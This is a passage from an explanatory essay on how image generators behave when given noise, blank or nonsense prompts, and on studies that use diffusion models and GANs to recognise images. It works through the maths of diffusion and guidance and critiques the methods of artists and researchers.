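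The evidence for the leading closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they tested none of these models and cite forum posts and a bug report instead. The bug report, about GPT-6, describes a token repeating endlessly, which can happen for other reasons. Outsiders can ask a closed model to copy suspicious strings, as Land and Bartolo did, but they can't inspect its embeddings or count its training tokens, so they can't easily tell whether a fault arises because a token appeared too rarely in training.

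## Image generators asked for noise, blanks and opposites

Image generators also split their prompts into tokens, and artists have looked for prompts that make them behave oddly. One such prompt is a request for noise, which diffusion models are trained to remove. When the artist Eryk Salvaggio tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, he got abstract patterns instead of static. He concluded that the training data had no influence on the patterns. Whether he is right depends on how the model makes a picture.

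### How a diffusion model makes a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. An encoder network first compresses each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network turns latents back into pictures. In Stable Diffusion, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent with 64 by 64 positions and four numbers at each, which is 48 times fewer numbers than in the picture. All the denoising happens in the latent, which saves a great deal of computing.

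At each training step, the program mixes the latent of a training picture, $z_0$, with random numbers $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

When $t$ is small, the mixture is nearly all picture, and when $t$ is large, it is nearly all noise. The denoiser, a network with weights $\theta$, receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the encoded caption $c$, and predicts the random numbers. Training adjusts the weights to make this error smaller:

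$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Suppose a latent had only one number, 1. The program multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.6 times a random number, say 0.5, to get 1.1. If the denoiser correctly predicts 0.5, the program can recover the original as (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 1.

To make a new picture, the program fills a latent with random numbers, which the user can fix by choosing a number called the seed. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, and a set of rules called the sampler uses that prediction to produce a slightly less noisy latent. Some samplers also add new random numbers at every step and others don't, so two samplers can produce different pictures from the same seed, prompt and weights. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into a picture.

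The first prediction has to be vague because pure noise contains no information about any picture. The prediction with the smallest average error corresponds to an average of all the pictures that fit the prompt. If half of all landscapes have the sun on the left and half on the right, the average has a faint glow on both sides. Later steps start from a partly formed picture and settle on one side. In his essay for Outland, Briz stopped Stable Diffusion after a single step and got a semi-abstract landscape, warped as if seen through a tilt-shift lens.

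A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. The denoiser then computes how much weight to give each token at every position in the latent, a mechanism called cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser. The released Stable Diffusion instead uses CLIP's text encoder with its weights fixed, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that developed the model.

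The prompt alone has a fairly weak influence, so the program exaggerates it, a technique called classifier-free guidance. For later versions of Stable Diffusion, the developers left out the caption in 10% of the training examples, so that the denoiser also learned to predict noise without a prompt. At each step the program makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, then enlarges the difference:

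$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

The guidance scale $s$ is often 7.5. If the prediction for one number in the latent is 0.50 without the prompt and 0.54 with it, the program uses 0.50 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.80.

A negative prompt names something the picture should not show. In the formula, the usual software replaces the prediction for the empty prompt with the prediction for the negative prompt. Suppose the negative prompt is "Marlon Brando", with a prediction of 0.54, and the main prompt is empty, with a prediction of 0.50. The program then uses 0.54 − 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.24, which is well below both predictions.

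### Salvaggio's explanation

In *Writing Noise into Noise, Revisited*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio describes his experiment of prompting an image generator for noise. He reasons that the picture starts as noise, so the model immediately finds what he requested. An image recognition system, such as CLIP, then classifies the picture as noise. The program goes on to sharpen edges and gather the noise into clusters, and the recognition system classifies every result as noise too. In his view, the model's weights therefore play no part, and the picture shows the noise itself. He adds that the pictures don't resemble anything linked to noise in the training data.

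But Stable Diffusion has no such recognition step. It uses only CLIP's text encoder, which processes the prompt before the denoising begins, and nothing compares the unfinished picture with the prompt afterwards. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes a safety checker for sexual content, but the checker examines only finished pictures, so it can't steer the drawing. Salvaggio's account better fits programs such as Direct Ascent Synthesis, in which CLIP scores the picture at every step.

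The weights also affect every picture, whatever the prompt, because the denoiser uses them for each prediction. The usual samplers can rescale the numbers in a latent and add random ones, but they treat each position separately, so they can't gather noise into clusters on their own. The clusters must come from the denoiser or the decoder, and both learned their weights from pictures.

Suppose a model had learned to draw static perfectly, and the latent of a picture of static is itself a set of random numbers with the same spread as the added noise. Nothing in a mixture would then distinguish the picture from the added noise, and the best prediction of the noise would be $b_t$ times the mixture. For the mixture of 1.1 in the earlier example, that is 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66. The program would estimate the clean number as (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.66)/0.8 = 0.88. If the next step has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.436$,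 and the sampler adds no new noise, the new mixture is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.436 × 0.66, or about 1.08, barely different from 1.1. Smaller steps would change it even less.

So a perfect model of static would leave its starting random numbers nearly unchanged. (Compression by the encoder may make real static less random, which would complicate the calculation.) Salvaggio's patterns therefore reflect how far the trained denoiser departs from this ideal. A denoiser trained mostly on photographs and artwork tends to produce edges and shapes from a random latent, even when the prompt describes none.

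The decoder makes static even harder to produce. An 8 by 8 pixel patch has 192 colour values, but the latent represents it with only four numbers. The decoder has to fill in most of the fine detail, and Rombach and colleagues trained theirs to make that detail realistic.

Salvaggio may well be right that the pictures look unlike anything linked to noise in the training data, but that data could still have shaped them. The denoiser uses the same weights for every prompt, and it learned them from all the training pictures, not only those with "noise" in the caption. In Cybernetic Forests' *How to Read an AI Image*, he takes the opposite view of other pictures, calling every AI-generated image an "infographic about the dataset".

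That essay also shows that inferring a dataset's contents from generated pictures is uncertain. Salvaggio asked DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, for photographs of people kissing, and every couple was a man and a woman. OpenAI hasn't released the training pictures, so he couldn't check whether they included few same-sex couples. He instead searched LAION, a collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and was surprised that almost all the results for "kissing" showed women kissing women. Other possible causes of such gaps in the output, he writes, include content moderation and censorship. His method therefore includes checking interpretations of the pictures against the data where possible.

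### Comparisons that could settle the question

A weaker version of Salvaggio's reading may still hold. He calls the pictures a revelation of the system's writing process, and they could show how the program draws when the prompt specifies little. He also reports far more boring results from newer samplers, and duller ones from more advanced models. The sampler is an untrained part of the drawing procedure, so if changing it alone makes the patterns duller, they depend partly on the procedure. The more advanced models have different weights, which suggests that training matters too, although they usually also differ in design. Both reports are informal, and a new sampler also changes pictures of ordinary subjects such as barns and flamingos.

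Anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion could separate these influences by keeping the seed fixed and changing one other thing at a time.

| Change | What it would mean if the picture stayed much the same |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt instead of "noise" | The word "noise" has little effect |
| Unrelated prompt, such as "a red barn" | Most of the pattern comes from the starting noise |
| Different sampler | The choice of sampler has little effect |
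| Weights from another version of the model | The difference in training has little effect |
| No denoising, so that the starting latent goes straight to the decoder | The decoder alone can produce the pattern |

With twenty seeds, this would take 120 pictures, including the originals. Someone who doesn't know how each picture was made should judge which ones are alike, because a person who expects "noise" to be special may see differences that others wouldn't.

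The comparison with the empty prompt is the most important of these. If an empty prompt produces the same kind of pattern, the pattern is not specific to requests for noise. If it produces ordinary pictures and "noise" produces the patterns, the text encoder and the denoiser must have learned something about the word, which is the opposite of what Salvaggio concluded.

### Blanks, opposites and fakes

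In *Introspections*, described by Broad, the artist Philipp Schmitt gave blank images to models that translate photographs into line drawings and line drawings into photographs. The outputs were blank at first, but he kept feeding each one back into the same model, and after many rounds detailed shapes emerged.

This can happen if each pass amplifies small differences. If the first output differs from blank by a thousandth of the range from black to white, and each further pass multiplies the difference by 1.2, the difference covers about the whole range after 38 more passes. If each pass instead multiplied the difference by 0.9, it would fade away. The shapes therefore show which small differences the model amplifies, much as DeepDream pictures do. A blank image contains no objects, so we can't attribute the shapes to the input, whereas we could if the input were a cloud that looked a little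 like a bird. But a model with random weights may also amplify some patterns, and running one in the same loop would show how much of the result comes from training. The effect may also be negligible in ordinary use, where the model runs only once.

Steph Maj Swanson, who works with Salvaggio in a group of artists, asked an image generator for the opposite of Marlon Brando. Her prompt was "Brando::-1", where the −1 tells the program to move away from Brando. This led her to a second negative prompt, "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1", which produced a woman. If opposites worked as they do in arithmetic, it would have produced Brando. Swanson named the woman Loab, and the same woman kept turning up in later pictures.

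The guidance formula helps to explain why Brando did not come back. A negative prompt pushes the picture away from something without naming anything to move towards. Many different pictures look nothing like Marlon Brando, and the weights and the starting noise determine which one the program produces. When the program then moves away from the logo, it has no record that it reached the logo by moving away from Brando.

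Broad describes Loab as an example of representations hidden deep within these models. The generator's weights could evidently produce her, but that is true of every picture it makes. To show that she has a special place in the model, someone would have to try many unrelated negative prompts with many seeds and count how often she appears. If she appeared for most of them, she would be more like a default output than the opposite of any prompt.

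In *Being Foiled*, Broad started with a pretrained generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that estimates whether a picture is real. The generator normally learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Broad instead trained it towards pictures that the discriminator classifies as fake. This resembles activation maximisation, except that it changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels of one picture.

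The results exaggerate whatever the discriminator treats as a sign that an image is fake. But a discriminator learns to spot the faults of the particular generator it trains with, and these may not be what makes a picture look wrong to people. Testing the results on a second, separately trained discriminator could show whether the exaggerated features are general signs of a fake or specific to the first discriminator.

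### Pictures that many prompts produce

Artists usually report the pictures that struck them most, so it is hard to tell how common an effect is. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect in Midjourney on a much larger scale in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They define default images as pictures that closely resemble one another despite coming from unrelated prompts.

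They first wrote 130 prompts that they expected Midjourney not to understand. These included invented names such as "Kirk Kirkson", misspelt words, web addresses, abbreviations, glitch tokens, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Midjourney's training data isn't public, so they searched a collection of 5.8 billion captioned pictures to check that the prompts were rare or absent. They ran every prompt once in version 6.1 with the same seed and got 520 pictures, four for each prompt. Two of the researchers then sorted the pictures by eye and identified ten default images. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

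The researchers suggest that Midjourney had learned from the many portraits of women in feathered hats, from Titian's paintings to Chanel's fashion shows, and had mistaken the feathers for whole birds. Like the guess about the dumbbell's arm, this is a guess about the training data based on one kind of picture, and nobody can check how common such hats were without the training pictures.

Adding a style, such as cubism, changed the look of a default image but not its subject. Adding familiar words to the prompt usually produced a picture of what those words described instead. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar default images, while older versions gave more surreal or abstract ones. Different seeds gave pictures that shared some motifs, but a viewer might not see the pictures as related.

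This dependence on the seed complicates the first result, because pictures that start from the same noise may share a layout even when the model understands the prompts. Simonen and colleagues could have measured this effect by running 130 ordinary prompts with the same seed and sorting the results in the same way. They did find some similarities between pictures with different prompts and seeds, so the shared noise probably isn't the whole explanation.

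To find out whether default images occur in ordinary use, they collected pictures from public Midjourney channels on the chat service Discord. They kept prompts of up to 25 characters, which left 189,432 prompts and 757,728 pictures from July 2022 to March 2025. They turned each picture into a CLIP embedding and grouped pictures with very similar embeddings. Then they removed groups whose prompts had too much in common. One rule removed any group in which the same word appeared in at least half of the prompts. That would catch "dragons at dawn" and "dragons at sea", but not "dog" and "labrador". The other rule used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and removed groups with an average similarity above 0.3.

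This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, or just under 5% of the collection. Half the groups had five pictures or fewer, and the largest had 100. Common subjects included floating islands, endless staircases and what appears to be the same person in picture after picture. Simonen and colleagues warn that the percentage applies only to their filtered collection, because they chose short prompts to make default images more likely.

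The researchers sensibly call the groups candidates. "Retired admiral" and "my uncle Karl" share no words and may score low for similarity, but both might produce a portrait of a grey-bearded man, and the portrait could fit both prompts. The researchers also chose the limits for grouping and filtering after inspecting the results of more than 100 combinations, and they report no independent test of how many groups are true default images. None of the ten default images from the first experiment appeared in the larger collection. They attribute this to most users having random seeds, which is a reasonable explanation, but the second experiment therefore confirms only the general effect and not the particular images.

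Their explanation is that an unfamiliar prompt leaves the model without direction, so it falls back on generic visual patterns. The guidance formula makes this more precise for a model like Stable Diffusion. If the denoiser hasn't learned to associate a prompt with anything, it predicts nearly the same thing with that prompt as with an empty one, so the formula has almost no difference to enlarge. Every such prompt should give roughly the same picture as an empty one with the same seed. Researchers could test this on Stable Diffusion, but testing it on Midjourney is harder because the company doesn't publish the model's design and its software may rewrite prompts before the model receives them.

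A further experiment shows that people can accept a default image as an answer to a prompt if its subject is plausible. The researchers took a prompt for a photograph of a woman with a black raven on her head, replaced "raven" with the invented word "Greagoft", and showed the resulting picture to 48 people alongside the original prompt. Their average satisfaction was 4.9 out of 7, slightly higher than the 4.6 for a different picture generated from an unaltered prompt. The researchers explain that the picture looked almost as if it could contain a raven. When the mismatch was easier to see, as with a missing arrangement of leaves and flowers, the average fell to 2.6.

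### Breaking a machine that people understand

Much of this work rests on the belief that a system's failures reveal how it works. This belief is hard to test on a neural network because nobody has a full account of the network to check the conclusions against. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoided the problem by studying a machine that engineers understand completely.

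They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I and Commodore 64. The processor has 3,510 transistors of the kind they tested. Borrowing a method from brain research, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then started three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They counted a game as failed if the processor did not draw its first frame.

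| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A neuroscientist who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of the 186 are *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading". No transistor is specific to a game. Each is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and a fault in that circuit stops any game that needs it before the first frame. Suppose *Donkey Kong* performs a certain subtraction while starting up, and the other two games perform it only later. A fault in the subtraction circuit will then stop only *Donkey Kong*. The experiment shows that the game needs the transistor, but not what the transistor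 does. With three other games, the same transistor might seem to have a different speciality.

Watching the working processor was also misleading. Jonas and Kording measured how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel the processor had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, as some neurons do. But the researchers knew the circuit, and none of the five transistors they published as examples directly helped set the brightness. They suspect that the transistors were more active at some stages of the game than at others.

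A processor is a poor model of a neural network in some ways. It has little redundancy, so nearly half its transistors are essential, and people designed it in separate modules. The comparison also fits Klingemann's altered weights better than a request for noise, which damages nothing. But damaging a system and asking it for noise can both lead to the same mistake of naming a part or a picture after the situation in which someone noticed it, as in "*Donkey Kong* transistor" and "the machine's idea of noise".

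Jonas and Kording argue that disabling transistors would be far more informative if the researcher could control exactly which instructions the processor was executing. If the processor did nothing but add, a transistor whose loss spoiled the sum would very probably belong to the adding circuit. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because the researcher could then have searched for one. Anyone running Stable Diffusion has this kind of control. They can set the seed, the prompt and the sampler, and can stop the program after a single step, as Briz did.

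## Image generators used to recognise images

Mordvintsev and colleagues made a classifier draw dumbbells. Other researchers have done the reverse, using image generators to work out what a photograph shows. They start with the photograph and look for the random numbers or the caption that best fits it.

### Searching for the code behind a photograph

The generator in a generative adversarial network turns a short list of random numbers, called a code, into a picture. Creswell and Bharath (2016), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, used gradient descent to adjust a code of 100 numbers so that the resulting picture would match a target pixel by pixel. A generator trained on handwritten characters from 30 writing systems could reproduce most test characters from 20 other systems, including small circles and edges. It could evidently draw some shapes that were not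 in its training data, perhaps because different scripts use similar strokes.

Creswell and Bharath (2018), in an extended version of *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, also looked at what the search failed to reproduce. They reasoned that if no code gives a good copy of a photograph, the generator may be unable to make that photograph or some part of it. Copies of red shoes had no laces, and none of three generators trained on celebrity faces could reproduce a face in profile. They compared raw pixels because judging the likeness with a second trained network would have let that network's training affect the result.

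But a poor copy may only mean that the search missed a good code. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* by using pictures that the generator had made, so a perfect code certainly existed for each one. With a 15-layer generator of church scenes, the usual search found neither the original code nor a close copy.

They therefore split the generator in two and searched only for activations that the later layers would turn into the photograph. If the later layers can't produce a photograph from any activations, neither can the whole generator, because the early layers only supply activations to the later ones. But the whole generator may also be unable to make a photograph that the later layers can produce, because the early layers may never supply the activations it requires. This search reproduced the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, which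 makes it a much better test, although it might still fail on a picture that requires a very unusual code.

Large human figures and fences disappeared from the copies when Bau and colleagues applied the search to photographs. The generator left them out rather than drawing them badly, as if they had never been in the scene. A segmentation program also labelled every pixel in 10,000 photographs and 10,000 ordinary samples of the generator's output, and people, cars and fences took up less space in the samples. These counts can't show whether the generator is unable to draw something or only rarely draws it, but they don't depend on a search.

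A search can also make a generator seem more capable than it is. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) used a version of StyleGAN trained only on human faces. StyleGAN passes a list of 512 numbers to 18 of its layers. Searching for a single list gave no reasonable copies, but allowing a different list for each of those layers, or 9,216 numbers in all, gave fairly good copies of cats, paintings and cars. Yet moving a face sideways in the frame could prevent the search from producing a valid face.

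Abdal and colleagues then blended the numbers for two different kinds of object, and the outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate pictures. They suspect that the early layers still make a face and the later ones paint over it. If so, the copy of a car shows how flexible the later layers are, but it reveals very little about what the generator has learned about cars.

### Choosing a caption by its errors

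In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to choose among candidate captions for a photograph. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no labelled examples of the task. Their program adds random noise to the photograph and has the denoiser predict that noise, once with each caption. It repeats this with new random noise in different amounts, averages the errors for each caption, and chooses the caption with the lowest average.

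The justification comes from Bayes' rule. For a picture $x$ and captions $c_1, \ldots, c_N$, the probability that caption $c_i$ is the right one is

$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x \mid c_j)}$$

Here $p(c_i)$ is the probability of the caption before anyone looks at the picture. Statisticians also call this a prior, but it is different from the kind that shapes a search. If the captions are equally likely beforehand, each $p(c_i)$ is $1/N$ and cancels out. The best caption is then the one with the highest $p(x \mid c_i)$, the probability that the model would produce this picture from that caption.

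A diffusion model can't calculate this probability exactly, but its prediction errors give a lower limit for the logarithm. After some simplification, the limit is a constant minus the average squared error, $E_i$. Li and colleagues use the limit in place of the logarithm, and the constant cancels out as well:

$$p(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-E_i}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j}}$$

The limit may be closer to the true value for some captions than for others, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the method will choose the right one. Only a test on labelled photographs can show how often it does.

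The table gives invented errors for a photograph of a dog.

| Random noise | "a dog" | "a wolf" | "a cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Second | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Third | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

The program chooses "a dog", and the formula gives the three captions probabilities of about 45%, 37% and 18%. The errors differ far more from row to row than from caption to caption. If the program had tested "a dog" only with the second noise and "a cat" only with the third, it would have chosen "a cat", with an error of 2.9 against 9.0 for "a dog". Li and colleagues therefore use the same noise for every caption.

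Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, independently developed nearly the same method. Sharing the noise reduced the computation about a hundredfold, and dropping implausible captions early reduced it by another factor of eight to ten. The method is still very slow. Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds to identify the breed in a photograph of a pet, and about 1,000 seconds to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Clark and Jaini consider the method mainly useful for studying what generators have learned.

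### How often the caption is right

Li and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of using Stable Diffusion 2.0 for recognition. They trained an ordinary classifier on pictures Stable Diffusion had made, and another on its internal activations when it processed labelled photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with two versions of CLIP for comparison.

| Method | Pet breeds | Aircraft | ImageNet |
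|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on generated pictures | 31.3 | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 75.9 | 35.2 | 56.6 |
| Comparing noise-prediction errors | 87.3 | 26.4 | 61.4 |
| CLIP, an early small version | 85.4 | 19.3 | 58.2 |
| OpenCLIP, a large version | 94.6 | 42.3 | 76.8 |

The first three rows use the same generator, Stable Diffusion, but its ImageNet accuracy ranges from 19% to 61% depending on the method. Someone who had tried only the first method would have badly underestimated what the model had learned.

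The researchers suspect that the generator would do better if its developers had not filtered out so many small or unattractive pictures from the training data. Under 1% of the pet photographs would have passed those filters. But 94% of the aircraft photographs would have passed, and aircraft had the lowest accuracy in the table, so the filters can't be the only problem. Aircraft models may be hard to tell apart, since both versions of CLIP did worst on them too.

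The comparison with CLIP is loose because the models learned from different data. Li and colleagues also tested a generator trained only on ImageNet, which got 79.1% of ImageNet photographs right. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs got between 70.3% and 81.2%. On ImageNet-A, the generator got 30.2% right, and the best of these classifiers got 20.8%. But ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ordinary classifier got wrong, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour a model that makes different mistakes. On two other collections of unfamiliar photographs, the generator was no better than they would have expected from its ImageNet score.

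They also tested word order, which CLIP handles badly, as Kazemi and colleagues' giant kitten suggested. The Winoground test gives a model two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", and the model has to match both captions to the right photographs. Stable Diffusion succeeded on 38.5% of these pairs and OpenCLIP on 33.0%, while guessing gives 25% and people score 89.5%. Since this version of Stable Diffusion uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, the improvement must come from how it relates the text to the picture. The improvement is small, and when the captions differed only in verbs, adjectives or similar words, Stable Diffusion scored 29.2%.

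Clark and Jaini compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Google's Imagen with CLIP on 13 collections of pictures. Imagen read house numbers correctly 63% of the time, and Stable Diffusion 13%. Imagen is also better at drawing legible text, so Clark and Jaini suggest that recognition tests could measure what a generator can draw. But the photographs of house numbers are tiny, and Stable Diffusion learned from large pictures. Stable Diffusion's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62% to 35% when Clark and Jaini shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. Some of its trouble with house numbers may therefore come from the size of the photographs rather than the text in them.

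### Shape, texture and added noise

People usually call a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin a cat, while many classifiers call it an elephant. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) gave such pictures to three generators and compared the answers with those of people and 52 other models. They measured shape bias, which is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a model names the shape in 60 pictures out of 100, the texture in 20 and something else in 20, its shape bias is 75%.

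| Model | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% |
| People, on average | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| Parti | 92% |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% |
| CLIP, one caption per class | 80% |
| CLIP, 80 captions per class | 57% |
| ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier | 21% |

A model with a high shape bias may still often fail to recognise the shape, because the measure ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. In Clark and Jaini's tests, Stable Diffusion named the right shape in 72.5% of such pictures. Shape bias also depends on more than a model's weights, since only the number of captions changed between the two CLIP results.

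One explanation for the generators' results is that a model learns about the shapes of objects by learning to draw them. Another is that noise hides fine texture, so a model given noisy pictures relies on outlines. Jaini and colleagues tested the second explanation by training a ResNet-50 on photographs with the kind of noise used in diffusion models. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test pictures. Much of the shape bias can therefore arise in a model that has never learned to generate anything.

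The noise doesn't explain everything, because Parti builds a picture token by token and adds no noise, yet it has almost the same shape bias as Stable Diffusion. The noise also made the ResNet-50 less accurate. Across 17 collections of distorted or unusual pictures, its accuracy fell from 56% to 43% when the test pictures had noise too, while Imagen got 71%. The three generators also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of learning to generate.

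### Whether generators avoid shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't part of that answer, like the arm that may have raised the dumbbell score. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that a model is less likely to rely on shortcuts if it learns to produce the whole picture from the label. They trained new generators from scratch on labelled data rather than repurposing existing ones, then classified with Bayes' rule, using diffusion models for pictures and a language model for text.

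The models were tested on five tasks where a shortcut fails for some groups of examples or where the test data comes from a new source. For instance, few of the blond people in one collection are men, so a classifier may learn to use gender to predict hair colour. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the worst-scoring group or the new source.

| Task | Ordinary classifier | Best of three methods against shortcuts | Generative classifier |
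|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Cell slides from a new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite pictures | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on all five, though its lead on blond hair was negligible. On ordinary test comments it scored 79.8%, much lower than the ordinary classifier's 90.6%.

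Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier has little more to learn from an example once a shortcut gives the right answer, whereas a generator still has to account for the rest of the picture or text. To test whether learning to predict the text was enough by itself, they added that goal to an ordinary classifier's training on the comments. It scored 35.4% on the worst group, compared with 35.7% without the added goal and 61.4% for a generative classifier of the same size. So predicting the text helps only when the model predicts it from the label.

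The dumbbell shows why this might work, and when it might not. Suppose that metal weights are visible in 99% of dumbbell photographs and 1% of others, and arms in 90% and 10%. If the two features are otherwise unrelated, a photograph with weights but no arm is 99 times more likely under "dumbbell" because of the weights, and 9 times less likely because of the missing arm. Overall, "dumbbell" wins by 11 to 1. But if the model detects weights less reliably, in 80% of dumbbell photographs and 20% of others, the first factor falls to 4 and "dumbbell" loses by 9 to 4. (These figures are invented.)

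Li, Kumar and Pathak found the same pattern in a simple simulation. When they made the genuine feature less consistent, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one, both on familiar data and on the groups where the shortcut failed. Their title is too strong, since a generative classifier favours whichever feature goes most consistently with the label, and that feature can be a shortcut.

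### When a generator fails to recognise something

A generator may fail a recognition test because of how the researcher extracts the answer. Muse, another Google generator, scored at about chance on clear, undistorted photographs when Jaini and colleagues chose the caption whose reconstruction was closest to the original. Given some wrong captions, Muse couldn't make a realistic picture and produced one close to the original instead, so the method chose the wrong caption. The researchers accept that another method might get better answers from Muse.

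Imagen's later stages, which enlarge a small picture, have a similar problem. They depend so heavily on that picture that changing the caption makes almost no visible difference, and Clark and Jaini found that they classify images poorly.

The amount of noise also affects accuracy. When Li and colleagues used a single noise level, they identified pets best with a medium amount. Presumably, the denoiser can predict the noise well from the picture alone when there is very little of it, and too little of the picture remains when there is a great deal. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they averaged the errors using a weighting other than the one from training, but Clark and Jaini got better results with a different weighting. Jaini and colleagues suspect that Clark and Jaini's weighting is why Imagen did so badly on pictures containing only fine detail.

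Rewording a caption often makes little difference. Clark and Jaini tried four standard wordings on one collection, and the accuracies were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. But what the caption leaves out matters a good deal. They tested whether Imagen could match colours to shapes in pictures of two objects. When both captions described both objects, its accuracy was 100%. When the captions named only one object, as in "a yellow sphere" and "a gray sphere", its accuracy was 66% or 73%, depending on whether the colour or the shape varied. Imagen often selected the caption with the larger object's colour, even when the caption gave that colour to the wrong shape. Clark and Jaini suggest that information about the colour of a large area improves denoising more than information about the colour of a small one. The low score on the short captions therefore doesn't show that Imagen can't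 connect colours with shapes.

Researchers can check their method with pictures the generator made, as Bau and colleagues did. If Stable Diffusion draws a recognisable spaniel from the caption "a spaniel" but the classification method doesn't pick that caption for the drawing, the method is probably at fault. A failure is also more convincing when it appears in two different tests. All three generators in Jaini and colleagues' study were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also struggled to draw an upside-down dog.

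### When it succeeds

A denoiser with random weights should predict noise no better with the right caption than with a wrong one. If the method identifies pet breeds far more often than chance, the model must have learned to connect the names with the animals. Accuracy is therefore better evidence of learning than good reconstructions, which VGG with random weights could also produce.

The generator may not use this information when it draws. In the invented example, the average error is about 5 and is only 0.2 lower for "a dog" than for "a wolf". Such a small difference can decide the classification but might hardly change a finished picture. To find out, a researcher would have to change the relevant activations, as with language models that retain the exact wording of their prompts. The researcher would generate pictures from the same seed and caption before and after the change and check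 whether a spaniel turns into another breed.

A video generator's output can contain the answer to a task. Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) prompted a video generator to segment pictures, detect edges and solve mazes. If a video shows a correct path through a maze, the system must have used the necessary information while generating it. The error-comparison method can't show this. But the success rate depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. A system that solves a certain maze in one video out of five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. Reporting only the best of ten videos would therefore make the system look much more reliable than it is for a user who generates just one.
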